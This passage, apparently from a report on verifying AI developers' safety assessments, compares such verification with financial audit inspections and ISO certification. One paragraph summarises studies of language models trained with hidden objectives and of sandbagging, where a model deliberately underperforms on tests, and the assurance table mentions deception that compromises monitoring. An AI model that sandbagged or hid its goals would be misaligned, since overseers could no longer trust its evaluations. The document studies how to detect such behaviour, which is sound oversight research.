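The refusals invalidate the first step. The second step depends on the 75 percent danger threshold, which Larkfield may have no good reason for choosing. Half the answers might be enough to be dangerous if they are the important ones. The third step assumes that Larkfield releases the version it tested and that nobody connects the model to tools that make it more useful.

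To test quality, the verifier needs an unredacted safety case and someone who understands the subject, but not necessarily access to the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists some typical faults that such a review can find. Developers may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, select favourable results, argue in a circle, or assume that attackers won't try simple techniques. Haddon-Cave, drawing on the safety engineer Tim Kelly, adds the "apologetic" safety case, in which developers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why this is fine. Haddon-Cave also warns that large diagrams of an argument can make people overconfident in it.

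A safety case written to prove that a system is safe tends to reach that conclusion. One remedy is for the verifier to write the best argument that the model is dangerous and check whether anything in the developer's evidence rules it out. Nothing in Larkfield's evidence would rule out such an argument.

This method takes the evidence as given. A logical argument can rest on a false number, and the documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they work under attack.

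### Running the tests again

In re-performance, the verifier independently repeats part of the original work and compares the results. The verifier needs the same model version or a nearly identical one, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and enough computing time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors rarely repeat everything and usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold. Re-performance can reveal coding errors, biased scoring, and scores that depend heavily on small changes in wording.

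If a verifier reruns a developer's test and gets a different score, that doesn't prove the developer made a mistake, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If the answers vary independently, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between two runs of a 300-question test. The verifier should decide before the rerun how large a gap would matter.

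A matching score doesn't prove much either, because a verifier who repeats Larkfield's test with Larkfield's scoring will again get about 52 percent. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmatory and robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or checking the reasoning. Reviewing the methods could catch Larkfield's treatment of refusals, which repeating the test would miss. In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods, such as designing new tests or attacking the safeguards as a malicious user might. They could give a version of Larkfield's model that doesn't refuse a practical planning task, and find an ability that the original questions never measured.

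Independent testing usually takes more hands-on access and time, and its quality depends on the testers. It may also leave the developer's own process unexamined. Outsiders could find a model safe even if the developer assessed it carelessly, and they may not test the next model as closely.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But the evidence that a model is far from the threshold often comes from the developer's own tests. Larkfield's model, for example, appeared to be 13 points below its release limit. A verifier probably needs at least a small independent test before deciding that targeted confirmation is enough.

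The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outside experts help the developer design or run its own tests. This can improve an assessment a great deal, but it isn't verification. Readers can't tell whether the experts supplemented or verified the assessment if the report's only description of their work is that "external experts took part."

### Planting flaws

None of these methods shows how many problems a process normally misses. A verifier can estimate this by planting known flaws and counting how many the process finds. The verifier needs permission to alter a copy of the model or its safeguards, a few employees who can keep the secret, and a reliable way to keep the planted flaws from reaching customers. A verifier could also test the review of paperwork this way, by putting ten wrongly scored answers into a set of test records and seeing whether the internal reviewer notices.

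Suppose a verifier plants 20 flaws in the safeguards of Larkfield's model. Larkfield's red team, which doesn't know what was planted, finds 12 of them, along with 27 real flaws.

Detection rate = 12 / 20 = 60 percent

Estimated real flaws = 27 / 0.6 = 45

Estimated real flaws missed = 45 − 27 = 18

The estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted flaws. The 95 percent range for the detection rate is about 36 to 81 percent, which implies between about 6 and 48 missed flaws. This range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding the 27 real flaws, so the real uncertainty is wider.

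The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the team finds real flaws at only half the rate, 30 percent, there are about 90 of them and it has missed 63.
- The team finds each flaw independently. If one trick exposes eight planted flaws at once, the test contains much less information than 20 separate chances.
- The team searches as it usually does. People who know that a verifier has planted flaws may try harder, or stop once they think they have found them all.
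- The 27 real flaws are genuine and distinct, and planting the others neither created nor hid any.

The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the 18 missed flaws could include the worst one. It is also unreliable when the team finds no real flaws, because the formula then gives zero missed flaws. A team with a 60 percent detection rate would miss a single real flaw 40 percent of the time.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily when they had been trained in with synthetic documents than with demonstrations, and less easily when the models had been trained more heavily not to confess. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may therefore not predict the rate for another kind, let alone for flaws that nobody planted.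 The investigator did best with tools that worked from outside the model, and some tools that did well on their own gave it no advantage. So it's better to test the whole process than to add up scores for its parts.

Searchers' access also affects what they find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Several found it, relying heavily on samples of the training data, but the team without that data failed.

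*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is more cautious about what these exercises can prove. It reports a contest in which investigators tried to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. With ten models and one team of investigators, the contest could reveal weaknesses in the methods but gave no quantitative guarantee. Several techniques looked promising only once the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so the researchers do not treat this as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked blind. Likewise, if a developer claims, once the planted flaws are known, that its process would have caught them, a verifier should not treat that as strong evidence.

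Planted flaws are better for comparing red teams, or for exposing a bad one, than for counting the real flaws that remain. A red team that finds only 2 of 20 fairly easy planted flaws has a serious problem, however many real flaws there are.

### Comparing predictions with events

A verifier can also check an assessment against what happened later. This costs little and requires only dated predictions that the developer couldn't change afterwards, but it may take years. It catches habitual overconfidence, which is hard to see in a single report.

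Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that forecasts when its models will reach dangerous levels of ability. At the highest level of their scale for judging this work, a reviewer can recompute the accuracy of past forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. Suppose that before each of five releases, Larkfield put the chance of somebody publishing a way around its safeguards within six months at 10 percent, and it happened twice:

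Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.33

Somebody who always said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Larkfield looks overconfident, though five forecasts are weak evidence. Even if 10 percent had been the correct probability each time, the chance of two or more successes would have been about 8 percent.

Rare disasters provide almost no data for this method, so the predictions have to be about more frequent events, such as the next model's test scores or the number of incidents in a quarter. A developer could make its record look good by predicting only easy things, so the verifier should help choose the questions.

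### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer regularly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They separate this compliance review from an adequacy review of whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A developer can pass a compliance review by faithfully following a weak framework.

A reviewer can draw on four tiers of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to manage safety. Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, shows whether the steps exist. Operational evidence, from interviews and walkthroughs, shows whether people follow them. Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. Each tier adds confidence but also increases the cost of the review and the risk of a leak.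 Decoupling, the gap between a company's documented procedures and its daily practice, is hard to detect without at least operational evidence.

The reviewer must also turn the framework into something measurable. One option is to grade each commitment as it stands, which takes little effort but leaves much room for interpretation. Another is to break each commitment into controls and test a random set of them. To keep a safety case accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as two designated monitors and a quarterly threat-model review, each marked yes or no. These are easy to check, but a company could pass them all even if its monitors never noticed anything. A third option is to grade how mature a process is, from improvised to consistently excellent. This comes closer to testing quality, especially where the top grade requires results, as it does for forecasts.

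In the most demanding version of the review, accountants and subject experts would examine all four tiers every year and share detailed results with key stakeholders, and the developer would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. In the minimal version, an accounting firm would read structural documents and the company would announce that a review took place, which would check little more than existence.

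### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. A higher level doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
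| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several model versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to internals, log samples, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
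| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

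Higher levels are also meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for the part examined but not for the company as a whole. An auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled without examining an internal version that has broader permissions and poses more risk. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.

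For judging competence, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but largely trust the company's statements. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, read the records of its decisions and ask staff how those decisions were made. AAL-3 and AAL-4 mainly add protection against a company trying to deceive the auditors, rather than against poor work.

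The scale mostly covers access, time and methods, which are easier to certify than judgement, so an "AAL-2" rating could become a formality. QinetiQ, for example, had access to BAE's reports but didn't read them. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them.

They recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They were unsure about the top two levels, but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

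## What has inspecting financial auditors shown?

Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the AI auditors. The US already has one for financial auditors. For more than 20 years, its inspectors have examined auditors' files, judged whether the work was good enough, and published how often it wasn't.

### From Enron to the PCAOB

A company listed on a US stock exchange writes its own accounts. An outside auditor checks only some of the company's transactions and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. At most larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, then inspects only parts of some audits.

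The PCAOB exists because of Enron, an energy trading company that hid debts in partnerships it left out of its accounts. In November 2001 Enron admitted it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and a month later it went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen's staff shredded documents as Enron came under investigation. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

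Audit firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the PCAOB responsible for reviewing audit firms, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but companies still paid their own auditors.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms at least every three years, according to its *2025 Inspection Procedures*. Inspectors choose which audits to review without the firm's input. In 2025 they reviewed 64 at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). At Deloitte, they picked 48 audits mainly for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

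Inspectors read only part of each audit, concentrating on areas that are complex, important or often done badly. At Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. They read the work papers, the audit team's record of what it tested and concluded, and interview the team. If they suspect a failing, they discuss it with the firm and may then send a written comment form, which the firm can answer. The firm can also contest the draft report. Criticism of the firm's overall quality control stays secret if the firm deals with it within 12 months.

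Part I.A of the report lists the serious failings, where the firm signed its opinion when it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". Three of Deloitte's audits had such failings. In one, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue, but relied on those controls to justify a small sample. In another, it used a company's own report on customer discounts without checking the report's accuracy.

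A deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's file but not the company's books. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that the audit firm often goes back and does the missing work, which may confirm its opinion or uncover an error. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms and found 39 deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement of accounts among the 312.

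Part I.A therefore deals with quality, the third of the four levels of checking, and does not settle correctness. Larkfield's virus assessment would belong in Part I.A. Part I.B covers other breaches of the rules, many of which concern conformity. Deloitte's entries there include two audit reports that lacked a required statement and a form that the firm filed late.

So inspectors can judge quality hundreds of times a year, with a lot of help from written standards. Every Part I.A finding against Deloitte cites a numbered paragraph of an auditing standard. An AI verifier who objects to Larkfield's scoring of refusals has no such paragraph and would have to argue from general phrases such as "high scientific and technical rigour".

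### The deficiency rates

The deficiency rate here is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) gives the rates from 2020 onwards, and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) adds the latest.

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
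| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% (39% in the first estimate) |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

The all-firm rate counts each inspected audit equally, although the Big Four's clients make up about 80 percent of the US market by value. Smaller firms do much worse. In 2025 the rate was 32 percent at US firms that audit 100 or fewer listed companies and don't belong to a global network, and 58 percent at their foreign counterparts. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two networks after the Big Four, had rates of 34 and 33 percent.

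Audits of brokerage firms fall under a separate inspection programme, and their results are even worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of those they picked in 2025, down from more than 75 percent in 2024. The sample was small, at 103 audits.

Financial auditors are licensed and follow detailed standards, and their firms know they will be inspected. But even in the best year since 2020, inspectors found that nearly one in four of the audits they reviewed didn't support the auditor's opinion. AI risk assessment has far fewer of these safeguards, so if a new AI inspectorate found no bad work, the most likely explanation would be that its inspections weren't thorough enough.

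### What 3 deficient audits out of 64 can show

Deloitte's rate for 2025 was 5 percent, or 3 audits out of 64. If those 64 were a random draw from a large number of similar audits, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate would be about 1 to 13 percent, which includes KPMG's 12.5 percent, or 8 out of 64. Two equally good firms would differ by at least as much as these two did about one time in five by chance, so one year's figures are weak grounds for preferring Deloitte.

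That range accounts only for random sampling error, and most of the 64 weren't chosen at random. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits. A hundred are risky, and 20 percent of those are deficient. The other 900 are routine, and 2 percent of those are deficient. That makes 38 deficient audits, a true rate of 3.8 percent. Inspectors who review 48 risky audits and 12 random ones should expect to find about 10 deficient audits in 60, or 17 percent. Applying that rate to the whole firm would give about 170 deficient audits instead of 38. If the inspectors switch to 30 risky and 30 random audits the next year, the expected rate drops to 12 percent even if the auditors' work hasn't changed.

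It would be natural to conclude that the published rates always overstate the problem, but that depends on how well inspectors can spot a bad audit in advance. Deloitte's report and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) contain enough detail to check this for two firms. Added together, their results are:

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-picked audits | Deficient among the others |
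| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 20 of 85 (24%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| 2024 | 21 of 96 (22%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| 2025 | 11 of 96 (11%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |

In 2023 the audits that inspectors picked for risk were no worse than the rest, but in the next two years they were much worse. So no fixed correction would turn the rate found in audits picked for risk into a rate for all audits.

Randomly selected audits are the natural basis for estimating a firm's overall deficiency rate, but there are too few of them. Inspectors found no deficiencies in Deloitte's 12 in 2025, a result compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent. Any such estimate would also cover only failings that inspectors could find in the areas they chose to read.

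The PCAOB warns in each report that the audits it selects aren't representative and that results aren't necessarily comparable between years or firms. But its inspections page offers charts to help readers "compare inspection results".

### Did audits improve in 2025, or did inspection soften?

The Big Four's rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a single year. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds of a random fluctuation that large at 1 in 14,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). His calculation ignores the fact that inspectors choose some audits for their risk, but the drop is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. At Deloitte and KPMG, inspectors picked 48 audits for risk and 12 at random in both years, so a shift toward random selection doesn't explain the drop there.

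There is a decent case that audits got better. The fall in rates began in 2024, under a board that had pressed firms hard to improve, and PCAOB staff at the time credited more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. In September 2025, months before the new board members arrived, then acting chair George Botic already expected the large firms' 2025 rates to fall again, as Ho reported. Firms were also preparing for QC 1000, a stricter standard for their internal quality control that the PCAOB adopted in 2024, and a PCAOB (2026) release says that many improvements followed from this. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but EY would be unlikely to credit lenient inspectors even if they were the cause.

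Kramer suspects that inspection softened. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, and the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, once worked at EY. EY also had the steepest fall, from 28 percent to 5 percent, and its report was the last of the four, dated two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's. Kramer thinks the delay may mean that firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to drop findings that staff had proposed. The law keeps that process confidential, and Kramer admits that this explanation is speculation.

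Kramer also argues that a rate of 8 percent is implausible because the earlier trend would have led to 14 to 17 percent. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the trend starts in 2022, when rates were already high. In 2020, the Big Four's rate was 12 percent and Deloitte's was 4 percent.

The enforcement record is ambiguous too. Penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 disciplinary actions that year, close to the 2020 to 2024 average. But the PCAOB had finalised 31 of them before Williams left.

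Results elsewhere don't settle whether US audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. The deficiency rate fell from 52 percent to 18 at mid-sized US firms outside the global networks, which suggests the new board wasn't only protecting the Big Four. The rate rose slightly, from 24 percent to 26, at foreign members of those networks, so inspectors probably didn't go easier on everyone. Audit regulators worldwide also reported slightly more findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. That makes a sudden improvement in American audits look a little odd, but the American firms may have invested more.

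A published deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. The rate is 8 percent if 10 percent of audits are deficient and inspectors report 80 percent of those, but also if 20 percent are deficient and inspectors report 40 percent of those. The written procedures don't show which case is true, because strictness lies in how inspectors apply them. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describe the same steps as the 2025 version.

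Some of the improvement is probably real, because it started before the change of leadership and showed up in the early results. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 12-point drop is real. The PCAOB could find out by giving inspectors a mix of files from 2024 and 2025 to judge again, with the dates and earlier findings removed. It could also plant failings in some of them. In October, Logothetis said the PCAOB was still working to identify the factors behind the results.

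### How KPMG got the lists

A rate can also fall because a firm knows which audits the inspectors will review. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. Sweet brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year and shared it with senior partners. In 2016 and 2017 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, leaked further lists to Cynthia Holder, whom KPMG had also hired from the PCAOB, and she passed them to Sweet.

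The 2016 list gave KPMG extra time to prepare for inspection. Firms always learn which audits inspectors will review before the inspection starts, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019) describes. But auditors then had 45 days after issuing an opinion to complete their files, and the normal notice came after that. The 2016 list arrived while some files were still open. KPMG partners had those audits reviewed a second time and could fix problems before the inspectors saw them, while the audits that weren't on the list got no second review.

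The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner heard that one of their own audits was on the list and reported it. Prosecutors charged six people the next year, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. The penalty also covered a second scandal, in which KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had changed the pass mark on the exam server, and at times passed with less than 25 percent of their answers right. Several of these exams tested skills that inspectors had found lacking.

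The precaution is easy for an AI verifier, which can copy all of the developer's test logs before revealing which tests it will examine more closely. The verifier's own staff also need monitoring, especially if they hope to work for the developer.

The PCAOB's current plans could make it easier to predict which audits it will inspect. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might let them inspect more audits, and firms know a lot about their own clients. But a firm whose assessments guide the selection can partly predict which audits inspectors will select, and has some reason to rate its weakest audits as safe. Continuing to select a good number of audits at random would limit both problems. A draft strategy would also focus inspections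 on firms' quality control systems, the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports, while the PCAOB reconsiders whether parts of QC 1000 cost more than they are worth.

### Do inspections make audits better?

Researchers can't answer this from deficiency rates, even if the inspectors never change, because the rates cover only inspected audits. They have had to look elsewhere for uninspected audits to compare.

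Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, so the PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but China and some European countries kept its inspectors out for years. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The main reason for doubt is that countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits. But the comparison suggests that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors work, which would matter for AI, where a verifier will never get to most assessments.

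Clients seem to value inspection too. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 percent in market share over uninspected competitors after the PCAOB published their inspection reports. This measures what clients believed about the quality of the audits, which may differ from their actual quality.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) followed the same audit firms over time. They compared years when inspectors found many failings in a firm's work on internal controls with years when they found few. After bad results, firms gave more clients an adverse opinion, which means the auditor concluded that the client's controls didn't work. The firms also charged higher fees, which is consistent with more work.

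DeFond and Lennox checked whether auditors in trouble with a regulator were failing more clients just to look tough, and found that the extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts did contain errors. So the auditors seem to have become better at finding weak controls.

Some of the benefit may come from auditors leaving the market. In an earlier paper, *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. These firms had complied less well with the PCAOB's rules than the ones that stayed. After their clients moved to new auditors, the clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Other parts of the 2002 law also raised the cost of auditing in those years, so the benefit can't all be attributed to inspection.

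Aobdia also had access to confidential PCAOB data on individual audits. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), Aobdia found that firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors found it deficient, and that the effect spread to audits that weren't inspected.

Inspections would be of little use if inspectors were only penalising untidy paperwork. *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compares the findings of inspectors and of firms' internal reviews with 15 measures that academics use to judge audits. Many of the measures had little to do with the findings, but deficient audits were more likely to involve accounts that the company later had to correct. Finding weak evidence behind an audit opinion therefore doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong, but it makes it more likely that they are.

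## Do certified management systems change what organisations do?

A management-system certifier looks at how an organisation plans, records and corrects its work, on the theory that a well-run organisation will usually do good work. The PCAOB's inspectors, by contrast, judge finished pieces of work.

A management-system standard is a set of requirements for running some part of an organisation. The company has to set a policy and targets, decide who is responsible for what, identify its risks, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They leave most targets to the company, so a certificate tells a reader about the system and much less about its results:

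| Standard | Subject | What a certified company has | What it could still have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 9001 | Quality | A process for handling complaints and faulty goods | A mediocre product |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | Environmental targets and records of progress | High emissions |
| ISO 45001 | Workplace safety | A process for finding hazards and investigating accidents | A high injury rate |
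| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI | A process for assessing the risks of its AI systems | A dangerous model |

In LRQA's *The Future in Focus*, a speaker for the certifier points out that OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, doesn't require any particular level of safety performance. ISO 14001 requires a company to commit to obeying environmental law but sets no emissions limit. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) notes that ISO put the measurement of environmental performance in a separate standard.

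### How a certification audit runs

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, which follows the audit rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit, interview staff, watch some of the work and check a sample of records to see whether the company meets the standard and follows its own procedures.

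The auditors write up any failures as nonconformities. One missing training record would probably be minor. If the company had no way of knowing who was trained, that would be major, because it would cast doubt on the whole system. The company has to correct major nonconformities before it gets a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors do a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

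Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and Accredia in Italy, check certifiers by reading their files, visiting their offices and sending assessors to watch some audits. They also evaluate one another under international agreements. Watching an audit does test the auditor's competence, but assessors watch only a few audits, and the auditor knows they are there. Accreditation bodies don't normally repeat the audit. Companies also usually pay their own certifiers, which experiments suggest makes auditors more lenient.

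### Why checks drift towards paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which an organisation keeps procedures on paper while its staff carry on as before. Organisations adopt procedures partly because customers, funders and governments expect them, and decoupling lets them meet those expectations even though the procedures may get in the way of the work. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when a manager writes a sensible procedure but staff stop using it in a busy month and never take it up again.

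Michael Power, an accounting professor, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors often fail to notice when a management system hasn't changed what an organisation does. Outsiders want assurance about things that are hard to observe, such as good teaching or safe engineering. They lack the time and expertise to judge the work directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then has to produce records that an auditor can check, and work that leaves no record, such as an engineer spending an afternoon worrying about an odd result, counts for less. When something goes wrong anyway, people usually demand more audits.

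Power thought this could end in decoupling, where the paperwork has little effect on the work, or in colonisation, where the audit changes the work itself and staff come to care about whatever the auditor measures. Colonisation may be the bigger danger for AI developers. A safety team could replace open-ended probing of a model with a test that gives a tidy score, and everyone on the team might sincerely believe the assessment had improved.

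*The Audit Society* is an interpretation of how auditing spread, mostly in Britain, and doesn't measure how often either outcome occurs. Records are also useful, since a verifier would never have found the refusals without Larkfield's test logs.

### Inside certified sites

Olivier Boiral, a management researcher, looked for decoupling in nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) reports that much of the adoption was ceremonial. Companies used the system to show outsiders that they conformed, but it was only weakly connected to daily work. Boiral later compared certification to a degree, saying that companies cram before audits as students do before exams. Nine case studies can show how decoupling happens but not how common it is.

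Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) compared facilities certified to ISO 14001 with uncertified ones, and looked at how well the certified ones had implemented the standard. Overall, certified facilities did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well performed better. So the standard may work when people follow it, but a customer can't tell from the certificate whether a facility does.

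Differences in how closely organisations follow a standard could explain why studies of certification disagree. Suppose a quarter of certified factories follow the standard closely and cut their emissions by 20 percent, and the rest change nothing. If the factories are the same size, the average cut is 5 percent. A study of thousands of factories might detect that, but a study of 50 probably wouldn't.

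### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. SA8000 goes further than the ISO standards above, since it requires a safe and healthy workplace as well as a system for managing one.

According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. The windows had grids over them. The builders had put in an illegal wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. (In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire, but arson doesn't explain why people couldn't get out.)

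Social Accountability International (SAI) owned the standard, and its sister organisation, SAAS, accredited certifiers, including RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate. The campaign group says RINA never visited the factory and subcontracted the audits to a local company, RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited and which had a reputation for approving an unusually high share of factories. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that two inspectors had visited the factory.

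An auditor who visits a factory should be able to find a locked door, unless the factory has prepared for the visit. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them if they didn't lie to auditors. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that it put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. If that is right, the auditors may have accurately recorded what they saw. They would have had a better chance of finding the truth if they had visited unannounced or interviewed workers away from the factory.

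Afterwards, RINA blamed the government for not following up its own inspections and said that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. SAI and SAAS called RINA "solely responsible" for the decision to certify. In December 2012, they banned certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan.

In 2018 survivors' and campaign groups, including the Clean Clothes Campaign, filed a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD's summary, RINA replied that it had followed the accreditation rules. It refused to sign the settlement that came out of mediation. Italy's National Contact Point (2020), the government office that handled the complaint, recommended that RINA match its checks to the risks of the country and industry, and make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability. The office did not publish the conciliator's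 report because RINA objected.

If RINA's defence is true, its audit followed every accreditation rule and still passed a factory with locked exits, so the rules failed as well as the auditor. We can't work out a failure rate from one terrible case, though, or tell how many factories unlocked their exits to get a certificate.

### Do certified organisations perform better?

Certified organisations can have better results because good organisations are more likely to seek certification (a selection effect) or because certification improves them. A customer choosing a supplier can benefit from either effect. A government considering compulsory certification needs it to improve organisations, because there is no selection effect when all of them must be certified.

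*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), the most useful study here, combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for US workplaces. Workplaces that later got OHSAS 18001 certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. Certification then reduced total injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 percent, and cases serious enough to involve a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24 percent.

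To separate the two effects, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Some invented figures, for injuries per 10,000 workers, show how this works:

| | Workplaces that certify | Similar workplaces that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 400 | 500 |
| After | 288 | 450 |

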